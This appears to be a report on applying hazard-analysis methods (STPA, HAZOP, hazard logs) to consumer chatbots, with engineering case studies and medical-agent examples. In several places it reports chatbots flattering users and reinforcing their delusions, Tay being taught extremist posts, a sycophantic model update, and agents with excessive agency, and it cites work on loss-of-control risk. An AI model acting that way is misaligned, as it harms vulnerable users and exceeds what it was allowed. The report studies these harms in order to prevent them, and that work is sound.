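None of these warnings covers an agent that deletes files. Stanley and Lettie's closest category is for chatbots that make commitments their operators did not intend, such as agreeing to sell a car for a dollar. A better precedent comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit that publishes lists of common risks. Its entry on "excessive agency" covers models with more power to act than they need. Engineers can act on this warning more easily than on the warnings about dependence, because they can take permissions away.

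People looking back at old warnings tend to pick out the ones that came true. Weidinger and colleagues called over-reliance an "anticipated risk" that needed further analysis, but they gave the same label to disinformation, email scams, malware and mass surveillance. A product manager who read the list in 2021 could not have known which item to work on first. This objection is much weaker against OpenAI's warning, which concerned one product and drew on what testers had said to it. Østergaard's warning was also narrow, but it was a guess, and he was writing for psychiatrists.

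### From a warning to a test

In the same system card, OpenAI scored some other risks but not emotional reliance. The web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) sets out a scale from low to critical, and states that OpenAI can deploy a model only if it scores medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance under "societal impacts" and said that it intended to study the subject further, but did not name a test, a limit or a person responsible. The company may have had unpublished internal tests, but it published no rule under which a bad finding on emotional reliance could stop a release.

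Stanley and Lettie came closest to turning warnings into requirements. They advise a developer to choose a priority risk, think of safeguards for each stage between the user's message and the reply, decide which ones the project has the resources for, and document the result, possibly as a requirements document. But the developer chooses the risk and is not required to choose emotional bonds.

Safety engineers usually link each hazard to a requirement, a test and a responsible person in a record called a *hazard log*. The entry below, including its numbers, is an invented example based on Østergaard's imagined user.

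| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Østergaard's editorial, August 2023 |
| Hazard | A user's delusion grows stronger while the user talks to the model |
| Requirement | The model must not confirm a delusion or add detail to it, however long the conversation lasts |
| Test | 200 conversations of 40 messages each with simulated users, half of whom state the delusion openly and half of whom only hint at it; psychiatrists grade the transcripts |
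| Pass mark | The model breaks the requirement in no more than 2 conversations |
| Owner | One named manager with the authority to stop a release |
| Timing | Before every release and every change to the memory feature |
| Status | Open until the model passes, and open again after each update |

Most of the effort would go into writing the requirement. Østergaard described a kind of user, but somebody still has to decide which replies to that user would be wrong. It is plainly wrong to agree that an agency is listening or to offer to help find the microphones. But flatly contradicting the user may not help either, and a few people who think they are under surveillance are right. The developer would need a clinician to write down what a good reply looks like.

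The test uses long conversations because a single reply can look harmless. *Situating Vulnerability* describes harm from exchanges in which each reply was warm and appropriate, but the sequence changed what the user believed. The test also includes hints because of an experiment by Yeung and colleagues, described in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts to several chatbots, which reinforced the delusions to varying degrees. The chatbots were especially likely to do so when the user expressed the delusions indirectly, so a developer that tested only blunt statements would overestimate its chatbot's safety.

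Suppose the next version of the model fails in nine conversations, eight of them with users who only hinted. The entry stays open, and the manager can either hold the release until engineers fix the problem or sign a statement accepting the risk and giving reasons. Either way, the decision is recorded with a name and a date. A company could have run a rough version of this test in 2023, with staff playing the users if necessary, so the example gives some support to the view that lack of knowledge was not the obstacle.

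### Analyses that changed no decision

NASA recorded the danger of falling foam in the space shuttle's hazard log, but this did not prevent the loss of *Columbia*. The original design required that no debris come off the external fuel tank, but large amounts came off on the first flight. On a later mission, a piece of insulating foam caused the largest area of damage yet seen on the heat-resistant tiles. NASA recorded this as Integration Hazard Report 37 and closed it as an "accepted risk". The report seems to have been a single line in the log, yet later reviews relied on it. Before the mission that preceded *Columbia*'s last, NASA reported a 99 per cent probability that no foam would come off the same area. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. Investigators later estimated the chance of losing foam there at 10 per cent.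 On *Columbia*'s last flight, foam from that area struck the wing during the ascent, and the shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003.

Hazards that were known and not acted on are one of four cases in Rae and Alexander (2017). *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* defines *probative blindness* as a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. The term applies only if someone carried out a specific activity, people intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety, and it left the decision-makers' beliefs unchanged.

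Australia's 2009 home insulation programme fits the "known and not acted on" view best. The government paid for householders to have insulation installed, and many new workers entered the trade. In February 2009, industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil insulation. The officials held risk workshops, hired consultants and produced a risk register in April. Their concerns about training and workplace safety faded during this process, and the final register left them out. Four young installers died between October 2009 and February 2010, two of them by electrocution where metal staples met the foil. After the first death, officials briefed the minister on the electrocution hazard but advised against removing foil from the programme. Rae and Alexander call the risk register a case of "retrograde probative amnesia", because the analysis destroyed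 knowledge the team had started with.

The other two cases support the argument less. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, its battery maker drove a nail through a cell and concluded that a short circuit would not spread. The safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, and both Boeing and the US aviation regulator accepted it. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 flight hours. The engineers had looked for the danger and got the wrong answer, rather than ignoring a danger they knew about. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the crew ran a pressure test to check that the well's cement barrier was holding. The pressure rose, which meant a leak, but the crew explained it away as a "bladder effect" and accepted a reading from a different pipe.

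Rae and Alexander distinguish probative blindness from two other situations. In one, nobody carries out the safety activity. In the other, which they call "neither blind nor safe", the activity persuades people that there is a danger, but they are unable or unwilling to respond. People who say that a chatbot company "knew" usually mean this second situation, and published warnings alone cannot establish it. If the managers had never read Østergaard's editorial, a hazard analysis would have helped them find the danger. If they had read it but were then reassured by a poor test, they needed a better test. If they believed it and released the product anyway, they needed somebody with the power to stop them. These cases look the same from outside, and companies rarely publish the evidence that would distinguish them, although OpenAI did give an account of its decision to release a sycophantic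 update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

The four cases also cannot show how often safety analysis fails in this way, because Rae and Alexander picked accidents in which beliefs about safety featured in the official account. They also present their explanations as hypotheses. They cite an estimate by Barton and Rae (2012) that about 20 per cent of accidents involve a hazard that a safety activity missed and could reasonably have been expected to find. The other 80 per cent may include accidents where nobody did an analysis and accidents where the hazard was too obscure for a reasonable analysis to find, so that figure is not the share in which people knew about the hazard.

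There is also evidence that people miss hazards their own industry knows well. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects* examined method statements, the written plans for doing a construction job safely, from three British projects and compared them with the hazards they should have identified given current knowledge. On the best of the three, 6.7 per cent of the statements identified every hazard. The share of hazards identified was at most 89.9 per cent on a nuclear project, 72.8 per cent on a railway project and 66.5 per cent on the third. Building sites are far more familiar than chatbots. If site engineers leave out a third of the hazards their colleagues know about, a warning in a psychiatry journal could easily fail to reach a software team. This weakens the claim that identification was not the problem, because the people building a product may not know about a hazard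 that a field has already identified.

### Managers as controllers

System-safety engineers reply that STPA also covers organizational decisions. Leveson and Thomas allow the control structure to include managers and regulators, so an analyst can examine "the developer releases a new version" in the same way as "the controller opens the doors". One unsafe version of that action is releasing a model before anyone has tested how it responds to delusions. The loss scenario might be that nobody has a duty to commission the test, or that the results go to a research team with no say over releases. The analyst would therefore record the fact that nobody is responsible for a hazard as a finding in its own right.

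Two of Rae and Alexander's cases suggest that this could work. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the engineers assessing the foam damage had little direct connection to the mission's managers, which the accident investigators called the most compelling reason for the poor communication. An analyst who had drawn the control structure beforehand could have seen the missing link between the two groups. In the insulation programme, the consultants later said that they had only run the process and that the department understood the risks, while the department's staff said that they had hired the consultants as the experts. An analyst would have asked which of them was responsible for the installers' safety and found that neither had a good answer.

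One reply is that a company can ignore this finding too. A report that nobody is responsible for the hazard goes to the managers who did not assign responsibility, and the analyst who wrote it has no authority over them. People who raise such concerns may also suffer for it. An industry representative in the insulation programme said officials had told him not to "rock the boat", and some of the engineers who assessed *Columbia*'s damage said they feared ridicule if they spoke up.

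Companies that build products on someone else's model may have even less reason to act. An anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that firms buying or licensing models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" for over-reliance because they have incentives to. This is one person's opinion, but the claim is plausible when a product earns more the longer people use it.

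The rejoinder seems right about companies that have already decided to go ahead, but it is less convincing about the many decisions that nobody has made yet. Rae and Alexander suggest that analysts become less thorough when there is no time or money left to fix what they find, and when a new finding would contradict earlier assurances. Both problems are smaller early in a project. The Google Maps team could easily act on its STPA findings because its system was still a design. A chatbot company that learned about a hazard at the same stage might do the same, whereas a week before launch it would have strong reason to call the risk acceptable.

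### Duties in late 2026

If companies can ignore a hazard analysis, the natural next step is to require them to do one and show it to someone else. As of October 2026, no law seems to clearly require a written hazard analysis for an ordinary consumer chatbot. This conclusion is tentative because the rules differ between countries and are changing quickly, and a court or regulator could interpret a general product safety duty as covering chatbots.

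The most recent evidence is about disclosure. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) describes binding AI law as a patchwork that concentrates on the developers of the most powerful models. The disclosure rules in the European Union's AI Act require companies to give notices to users and technical documentation to regulators, but not to report on the AI risks they face or create. Under the Hiroshima AI Process framework, an international scheme, developers report how they manage risk, but reporting is voluntary and nobody verifies the answers. A company could still have a duty to analyse hazards privately, and its documents for regulators might contain something like a hazard log, but the public would have no way to check.

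Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for acknowledgement of any of 24 AI risks. They found none in 32 per cent of the largest 100 companies, and estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62 per cent. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it. The sample includes only publicly listed companies, so it omits several leading AI developers.

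Developers' own policies have moved somewhat further. In 2025, Mylius found no systematic hazard-identification method in their safety frameworks, but later that year OpenAI described a five-step process for mental-health harms: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the approach, reduce the risk, and keep measuring. This resembles part of a hazard log. In a Georgetown Law critique (2025), three former US consumer-protection officials pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why it chose some kinds of harm and left out others, and that it had warned its future figures might not be comparable with past ones. They wanted to know who had signed off the latest release and how many pre-release tests had revealed sycophancy. They recommended that companies name the executives responsible, publish records of who authorised each release, and keep a public log of incidents. They did not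 expect companies to do this voluntarily, because these measures might conflict with how the companies make money.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting would change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that when the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. But outsiders can compare emissions figures from year to year, which is harder to do with hazard analyses because they are mostly prose. A chatbot company could meet a legal duty to report with a long document that lists no problems, much as the 787's batteries passed every review the regulator required.

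## The case that open-ended conversation defeats the methods

Some critics think hazard analysis doesn't suit general chatbots. People can ask a chatbot anything, so nobody can specify exactly what it should do or list the situations it will face. If the critics are right, a company with skilled analysts and a manager for every hazard they found could still have missed the hazards behind the incidents.

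### A goal without a boundary

The bluntest version of this argument comes from Jeffrey Snover, an STPA enthusiast who invented PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. He told Google's podcast that he joined Google partly to work on STPA and risk management. He has since retired from Google, and his profile page at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists him as a fellow.

In March 2026, after a workshop at MIT on the accident theory behind STPA, Snover wrote two blog posts. In the first, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, he takes the system-safety view that an AI model is only a component, and compares the model to a hard disk. Nobody can say whether a disk is safe without knowing whether it holds a hospital's only copy of its patient records or one of several copies in different cities. Snover would call an app safe if its only possible outputs were "hot dog" and "not hot dog", however clever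 the model inside it. He would judge the same model very differently if it gave diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check them.

In the second post, *Chatbots*, published on 30 March 2026, Snover (2026) applies the first step of STPA to a general chatbot and gets stuck. An analyst has to name the system's goal and its losses, but the goal of a general chatbot is to answer whatever the user asks. Snover calls this an infinite goal and says that it produces an "infinite loss space", because anything could go wrong with a product that has no limit on its purpose. There is also no set of requirements from which to write a safety specification. Developers can only list bad outputs, such as hate speech and instructions for self-harm, and patch each new one as it turns up, and Snover thinks this list can never end.

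Snover traces the problem to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and within 16 hours trolls had taught it to post neo-Nazi propaganda. In his view, nothing had broken, because Tay mirrored its surroundings as Microsoft had designed it to.

Snover concludes that a safe general-purpose chatbot is "metaphysically impossible", but that engineers can build a safe "chatbot for X". For a bank, the developer would first map the tasks the assistant should handle: account inquiries, transaction history, loan applications and fraud alerts. Software would then compare every input and output with the map and block anything outside it. More sophisticated systems would check the model's intermediate reasoning in the same way. The assistant might still get a loan calculation wrong, but Snover regards that as a normal bug that can be fixed in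 the usual way.

A chatbot's reply could lead to a loss in an unlimited number of situations, but the list of possible losses can be short, so "infinite loss space" seems to be the wrong name for the problem. STPA separates losses from the ways they come about, and even a product that does almost anything can have a short list: death, injury and the loss of a user's data. Snover's list is long partly because he counts anything that would anger a stakeholder as a loss, and a banking assistant would also have a long list by that standard.

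STPA partly addresses this objection because analysts work back from a loss, which lets them skip most of the system's possible states. Theo Klein, who appeared on the podcast with Snover, says that a system with *n* parts has about 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, far too many to check one by one.

Snover compares general chatbots to the Chevrolet Corvair, the car that Ralph Nader attacked in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, but this analogy also works against him. The improvements he has in mind, such as seat belts, padded dashboards and collapsible steering columns, protect people on any journey, so carmakers didn't have to limit where a car could go. Similar protections may exist for chatbots, whatever the user is talking about, so "impossible" looks too strong. It is still true that nobody analysing a general chatbot can ever say the analysis is complete.

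### Learning from use

Companies that make general chatbots tend to accept Snover's premise that nobody can predict everything people will do with a product. They conclude instead that the developer should release it in stages, watch what happens and fix the problems. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

The objection is partly right. A paid tester who talks to a chatbot for an afternoon will not become dependent on it, so a developer may need evidence from real users over weeks or months. STPA practitioners also settle for partial analyses. Klein says that his colleagues at Google rarely complete an STPA, usually because they find so many problems in the first fifth of the work. Snover adds that the MIT version suits nuclear plants and aircraft carriers, where engineers have to solve every problem, and that commercial software needs a compromise.

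When developers learn about hazards from use, the first sign of one may be somebody's injury. This is tolerable when a chatbot invents a film title, but not when it encourages a suicide. Developers also have to recognise harm in the data. In the usage figures, a user who has become dependent on a chatbot looks much like a satisfied customer, and one whose delusion it has confirmed may well give it a thumbs-up. Developers need a hazard analysis before release to choose well which signals would reveal these harms. They also have to act on what they learn, and OpenAI published no rule for doing so with its warning about emotional reliance.

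### One message, step by step

STPA and HAZOP have difficulty with exchanges like this hypothetical one. A user writes, "I've decided to stop speaking to my sister. Help me tell her." The chatbot drafts a kind, firm letter.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a letter breaking off contact with his sister. A HAZOP team would start with the design intent, which might be "give accurate help with what the user asked". Some guide words work well enough. NO means that the chatbot doesn't answer, OTHER THAN might mean that it writes to the wrong person, and PART OF might mean that the letter stops halfway. "MORE agreement" is harder to apply, because the right amount depends on facts about the user and his sister. If she has been stealing from him, the letter is just what he needs. If he wrongly believes that she is poisoning him, the same letter helps him act on a delusion. If he has been withdrawing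 from everyone except the chatbot, it ends one of his last relationships. The team can't tell from the design intent in which of these cases the letter is a deviation.

This is close to the published reason for leaving HAZOP out of work on frontier AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) needed a way to analyse coding agents that an AI company uses internally. They set HAZOP aside because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent, "rather than adversarial dynamics". They gave this reason in a single clause and did not try HAZOP, so it is a judgement about fit. Adversarial dynamics matter less here, since the man writing to his sister is not trying to defeat the chatbot.

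A more specific intent, such as "never help a user act on a delusion about another person", would make the letter to the supposed poisoner a clear deviation. But a team that writes this intent has already found the hazard, and the guide words can only help it find variations of it.

In STPA, the difficulty comes at the third step, where the analyst looks for contexts that make a control action unsafe. Thomas's train door had four variables, and if each has two values there are 16 contexts to check. For the action "send a reply", STPA's four types of unsafe control action still make sense, since a chatbot can wrongly send or withhold a reply. But the list of contexts never ends, because whether the letter is safe depends on the sister, on the user's health and on what the two of them said last year.

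The analyst can get further by splitting a reply into the specific actions it can include, such as "agree with a claim about another person", "draft a message to that person" and "suggest waiting a day". It is much easier to think of contexts in which each of these would be dangerous, but somebody still has to come up with the split.

The model also can't observe most of the facts that matter. The train had a sensor for each variable in its controller's process model, so the flooded tunnel was an exception, whereas a chatbot normally lacks information it needs. A user who hasn't slept for three nights may not mention it, and the model has only his text. An analyst using STPA would probably have found this gap, so it is not really a failure of the method. But the developer has no complete remedy, because asking every user about sleep, medication and friends would be intrusive, and some would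 not answer truthfully.

Harm can also build up over replies that are each acceptable. Suppose a user is 40 per cent sure that his sister is plotting against him, and every sympathetic reply makes him one percentage point surer. A reviewer would probably pass any one reply, but after 50 of them he is 90 per cent sure. A HAZOP team that examines replies one at a time finds no deviation. STPA has a category for control actions that go on too long, but a single reply is over as soon as the model sends it, so the category applies only if the analyst thinks to treat the whole conversation as the action.

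Carlucci and colleagues worried about a similar problem with AI agents. They rejected fault trees and two related methods partly because these assume an identifiable triggering event, and people may lose control of an AI system gradually without one. Alongside STPA they used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how normal variation in work can add up to a hazard when no single control has failed. They wanted methods that complement each other, which suggests they did not expect STPA to cover slow drift on its own.

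Finally, the product changes. When engineers replace a pump in a chemical plant, they can review the section of pipe around it. A model update can alter every reply while the control structure stays the same. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a change of this kind. Some of the analysis still holds after an update. Helping a user act on a delusion is as dangerous as it was before, so that row of the table still applies. But the developer has to repeat the tests that showed the old model avoiding it, and add rows for anything the new model can do that the old one couldn't.

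### The number of rows for one reply

HAZOP specialists knew about the problem of scale long before chatbots. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes a robotic walking frame that helps frail people to stand up, sit down and walk. Its design has 15 use cases, or separate jobs the robot does for somebody. The use case for standing up has nine conditions, such as "the robot is in front of the patient". Guiochet applies six guide words to each condition, which gives 54 possible deviations. In one, the patient tries to stand when the robot is not in front of her, and falls.

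Guiochet warns that a HAZOP gives questionable results when the study's boundary is too vast or poorly defined, and that the number of combinations can grow rapidly if the team goes into too much detail. Both problems are likely when a HAZOP is applied to open-ended conversation.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how many cases an analysis would have to cover. The reply node reconstructed earlier had four parameters, and HAZOP has seven basic guide words. Suppose that whether a deviation is dangerous depends on just six yes-or-no facts about the user: whether he is a child, is alone most of the time, is short of sleep, is in crisis, holds a delusion, and will act on the answer without checking it. These facts can combine in 64 ways.

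For comparison, suppose an agent has a fixed menu of five file commands (list, read, write, move and delete), and each command also has four parameters. Suppose three facts matter: whether a backup exists, whether the file is in the folder the user named, and whether the user has confirmed the command.

| | One reply | One file command |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 4 |
| Guide words | 7 | 7 |
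| Yes-or-no facts | 6 | 3 |
| Combinations of facts | 64 | 8 |
| Rows to consider | 1,792 | 224 |

All five commands come to 1,120 rows, fewer than for a single reply. At three minutes a row, the team would need 56 hours for the commands and about 90 for the reply. Many rows would be nonsense or duplicates, so both totals would be lower in practice.

A team could reasonably spend ninety hours on a product with millions of users, but six facts are far too few. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, so ten facts produce 28,672 rows and about 36 weeks of full-time work. The rows still leave out the history of the conversation. If each reply can do one of four things (agree, disagree, ask a question or change the subject), a conversation with ten replies can go in more than a million ways.

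Ordinary software with a file menu can also check all three of its facts before it runs a command, whereas a model has to guess most of the six facts about the user. This contrast holds only if the menu is fixed, because an agent that can type any command into a computer has an action almost as open-ended as "send a reply".

These totals are an argument against filling in a complete grid. They are a much weaker argument against starting from a loss and working back, as Klein recommends, because an analyst who asks how a chatbot could contribute to a suicide will go straight to a few dozen of the 1,792 rows. However, the analyst never looks at the rest and can't tell from the analysis whether any of them mattered.

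### Two medical agents with fixed jobs

*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of York, shows how well these methods can work on conversations with a limited scope. It analyses two medical agents, each with one task.

The first is a prototype that calculates insulin doses for patients with gestational diabetes. The patient types her weight and trimester. A machine-learning model extracts these from her message, and a fixed rule multiplies her weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester. The agent then inserts the result into a prewritten sentence.

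Aftab diagrammed the messages in this conversation and applied HAZOP-UML to each one. For the message that gives the patient's weight, the agent reads 7 instead of 70 under the guide word LESS. Under AS WELL AS, the patient also mentions that she is tired, which distracts the agent. OTHER THAN produced the worst case, in which the patient states her weight in pounds and the agent takes it for kilograms. A woman in her third trimester who weighs 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms, should get 63 units of insulin a day by this formula. If the agent reads 154 as kilograms, it tells her to take about 139.

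The analysis identified two hazards, a wrong dose and no dose, and produced seven safety requirements. Among them, the agent must ask for the weight in kilograms and read back the values before calculating, although reading back "154" without a unit would not catch the mistake. Aftab admits that the main hazards of such a simple agent were fairly clear from the start, but credits the method with uncovering details like the mix-up of units.

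Aftab chose HAZOP-UML over STPA, arguing that STPA is not ideally suited to complex interaction between people and computers. Carlucci and colleagues made the opposite choice a few months later. Both choices are reasonable, because Aftab was analysing a script with a correct next line, while Carlucci and colleagues were analysing a company full of people and agents with no script. A general chatbot looks more like the company.

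The other agent, which Aftab gives the pseudonym Hinata, is in use at several NHS trusts, where it phones patients after cataract surgery. It asks about five symptoms (significant redness, severe pain, disturbed vision, new floaters and flashing lights) and decides whether the patient needs to go back to the hospital. If every answer is yes or no, there are only 32 possible combinations of answers.

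Here Aftab applied the prompts of SHARD, HAZOP's software variant, to each flow of information, such as the patient's words on their way to the language model. The results reduced to four hazards:

- Hinata fails to refer a patient who needs to be seen.
- It refers a patient who doesn't.
- It refers a patient too late.
- It mistakes one patient for another.

The developers and clinicians then scored the risks in workshops. They gave a missed referral 4 for severity, because the worst plausible result is permanent loss of vision, for instance from a detached retina. They gave it 2 for likelihood, largely because of human supervision. Its overall risk score was 8, compared with 4 for an unnecessary referral. Under the supervision arrangement, two reviewers compare the transcript with the model's interpretation when the model is uncertain, and also check a sample of other calls.

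A technical stakeholder who had helped design Hinata and two clinicians evaluated the results. They agreed that the hazards were realistic. The technical stakeholder said that the main risks were sending back too many patients or too few, and the clinic's medical director wanted to add only that the right patients should reach the right place. Their agreement is mildly encouraging, but the interviews lasted about 40 and 30 minutes, no patients took part, and the evaluators were connected with the product. Aftab also had access to Hinata's existing hazard logs, so the study can't show that SHARD would have found the hazards without them.

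In the table for Hinata's response generation, Aftab marks SHARD's "commission" prompt as "N/A". This prompt covers cases where the system provides something that nobody intended, and one of the thesis's own examples is an out-of-context response. "N/A" makes sense for an agent that picks its sentences from templates. For a chatbot that writes its own, commission would be the longest entry in the table, because it would include flattery, encouragement and elaboration of a user's false beliefs. Aftab leaves agents built on large language models to future work, and expects the broad categories of failure to carry over even though the causes will differ.

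### Restricting the purpose

The most direct response to open-ended conversation is to make it less open, as Snover recommends. Another experiment in the thesis suggests that his input filter could work. Aftab trained a model to sort messages into 25 medical symptoms, and it correctly classified 99.4 per cent of 1,000 new symptom messages. Aftab then gave it 1,000 messages on other subjects. The model had to choose a symptom for each one, and it classified a question about a microwave's warranty as "skin issue".

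Software could, however, detect when the model was guessing. Aftab ran each message through the model 100 times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how widely the predictions spread. The average uncertainty score was 0.098 for the symptom messages and 2.025 for the others, so the software could block any message with a high score and pass it to a person.

These cases were easy because a microwave and a rash are clearly different topics. A bank would find it much harder to classify the message "My husband checks my account every night and I'm scared of him." It is about an account, so it falls within the map, but the customer needs more than account information. A filter that blocked the message might leave her with no help, but letting it through would send her to an assistant that nobody had designed to handle domestic abuse.

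A reader of Snover's post objects that the limits don't hold even for plain banking questions. A customer who asks why the bank refused her a loan wants an explanation that draws on credit law, the wider economy and her own debts. An assistant that can give one needs general knowledge, so it can't be confined to banking. The objection is partly right. The bank could have the assistant read out the recorded reason for the refusal and offer an appointment, which would be safe but less helpful. The more useful the bank makes the assistant, the more the problem of open-ended conversation returns.

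Restricting the purpose also doesn't help when the purpose is the source of the hazard. A "chatbot for companionship" fits Snover's formula, and every message from a lonely user who talks to it for six hours a day is within its scope. Snover is optimistic about a single front end that passes each request to one of many specialised AIs, each certified as safe. That might work for requests that clearly belong to one specialist. But the front end would also have to choose a specialist for a man who can't sleep because of his debts, and a harm that builds up across several specialists might be undetectable by any one of them.

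### Loops and classes

Another option is to analyse the loop between the user and the chatbot rather than judge every sentence. The analyst would treat "continue the conversation" as a control action and ask when it becomes unsafe, whatever the topic. This leads to general safeguards such as breaks in long sessions, limits on what the memory feature can store about other people, and a way to bring in a person. Looking at the whole sequence also lets the analyst deal with replies that are harmless individually but harmful together.

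A loop analysis can miss harm from a single reply, such as a wrong dose or a dangerous instruction. It also gives the developer only crude signals, such as session length. A novelist working on a manuscript until four in the morning and a man in a manic episode may have sessions of the same length, so a limit strict enough to protect the man will annoy the novelist. Hinata's human reviewers could tell such people apart, but they check short calls about five symptoms. If a chatbot had a million conversations a day and one person could read a hundred, reviewing even one per cent of them would take a hundred people and expose users' private conversations to them.

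The analyst can also group contexts into classes, as software testers do when they try one value from each range instead of every number. A team might sort users' messages into six classes:

- The user wants a fact.
- The user wants help with a piece of work.
- The user wants a decision made.
- The user wants company.
- The user states a belief that may be false and matters to him.
- The user is in crisis.

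With 28 combinations of guide word and parameter for each of six classes, the team has 168 rows to review, which is about a day's work. The row that pairs "MORE agreement" with a false belief would be hard to skip. Working by class is the best answer to the objection that there are too many combinations to review, and it makes a useful analysis of a general chatbot look feasible.

Using classes doesn't make the analysis complete. A request for a low-calorie recipe belongs in the first class, but the right reply changes if the user has an eating disorder, which no class mentions. Users also move between classes. The man with the sister might begin by wanting help with a letter and reveal an hour later that he thinks she is poisoning him. The model then has to detect the change from the text alone, which may contain only hints. Above all, the classes come from what the team already knows or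 can imagine, and another team might draw them differently. A team that had never considered chatbots as a source of companionship would have had five classes and 140 rows, and could have filled in every row without identifying dependence.

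## What would count as finding a hazard beforehand

Someone who analyses a product after an incident knows which row of the table matters, and can choose losses, parameters and user classes that lead to it. For example, any team sorting chatbot users into classes today would include people who want company, because the incidents have been in the news. Each choice may be reasonable, and the finished table will look just like one made by an analyst who did not know the incident would happen.

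Psychologists call the underlying error *hindsight bias*. Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments published in 1975. In one, people read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. Groups told that one of the other outcomes had happened rated that outcome as more likely too. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated its probability. An analyst therefore can't remove the bias just by trying to ignore what happened.

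In her *CAST Handbook* (2019), Leveson advises accident investigators to assume that people meant to do a good job, and to ask why their actions made sense to them at the time. This helps an investigator judge a product manager fairly, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether STPA would have found a hazard, because the investigator still knows what went wrong.

John Thomas made a similar point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the transcript of the NRC's *Briefing on Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2018), he said that putting a known problem into a fault tree does not properly test the method, and that the same applies to STPA. By his standard, a proper test needs engineers who don't know what went wrong and events that existing processes missed. It is fair to hold STPA to this standard because Thomas helped write the STPA handbook.

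### Four levels and a false-alarm count

A team that wrote "a passenger could die" and a team that described exactly how that could happen could both claim to have found the hazard. This report uses the scale below to separate such claims when judging the chatbot incidents. The scale is new and is not part of STPA or HAZOP. The example is the flooded tunnel from the train-door analysis.

| Level | What the analysis contains | Flooded tunnel |
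|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loss | Passengers die |
| 2 | The unsafe control action, or the HAZOP deviation, with its context | The controller does not open the doors when the train stands still in an emergency |
| 3 | The mechanism, as a loss scenario or as a HAZOP cause and consequence | Water enters the tunnel, the train has no water detector, and the process model still holds "no emergency" |
| 4 | A requirement and a test that the product would have failed | The doors must open within 20 seconds of the train stopping in a flood; engineers simulate a flood and the doors stay shut |

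A level 1 finding is worth very little, because almost any consumer product could contribute to a death and a cautious team will always list death as a possible outcome. STPA and HAZOP contribute most at level 2, because STPA's four types of unsafe control action and HAZOP's guide words are designed to produce such entries. An analyst usually needs outside knowledge to reach level 3, and only a level 4 finding could give a developer grounds to stop a release.

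When analysts reconstruct a hazard analysis after an incident, they should state which step of the method leads to each row of the table and use only facts that were available before the release. Hindsight can still affect the result, but readers can then see where it might have done so.

A high level means little if the analysis listed every plausible hazard. If a product has 50 plausible hazards and a team picks 20 at random, it has a 40 per cent chance of including the one that later causes an incident. A team that lists all 50 is certain to include it. Hong and colleagues derived 1,159 hazards for a hiking assistant, which is an extreme case of a long list.

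For this reason, each score also needs a count of false alarms, which are findings that the analyst made at least as prominent as the hazard but that did not come true. Suppose the hazard behind an incident is twelfth on a ranked list, the analysis describes its mechanism but no test, and three of the eleven findings above it also happened. The score is level 3 with eight false alarms. If the list is unranked, every other finding that did not come true counts as a false alarm.

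"False alarm" is a slightly unfair name for a hazard that has not caused harm, since somebody may have fixed it or it may cause harm next year. The number of false alarms is best used to measure how many other warnings the team would have had to consider. A product manager could plausibly have dealt with eight, but nobody could have dealt with a thousand.

### The pump that shut itself off

The closest thing to a proper blind test of STPA comes from nuclear power. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) was comparing hazard analysis methods for digital control systems. Its team described the work to a committee of outside advisers, as transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

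The test used a real event in a system that pumps cooling water into a reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives the pump. When an operator starts the system, a steam admission valve begins to open. At 17 per cent open, a switch sends an "enable" signal to the digital controller. To protect the turbine from an uncontrolled start, the controller closes a different valve, the governor valve, and cuts off the steam if the turbine reaches 1,000 revolutions per minute before the enable signal arrives.

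A turbine that starts from rest can't pass 1,000 revolutions per minute before the enable signal comes. But during a routine test, the admission valve was leaking and the turbine was already turning at about 700. The operators didn't know, because the control room showed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed. When they pressed the button, the turbine passed 1,000 before the enable signal came, and the system shut itself off. They tried two or three times with the same result. In a real emergency, the reactor would not have received water from this pump, even though the controller was working as its designers intended.

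Bruce Geddes, a member of EPRI's team, gave a block diagram of the system to Thomas and Blandine Antoine, another researcher at MIT, without telling them what had happened. Three days later they came back with a list of things that could make the system misbehave. The list included a late enable signal, which the plant had blamed for the event.

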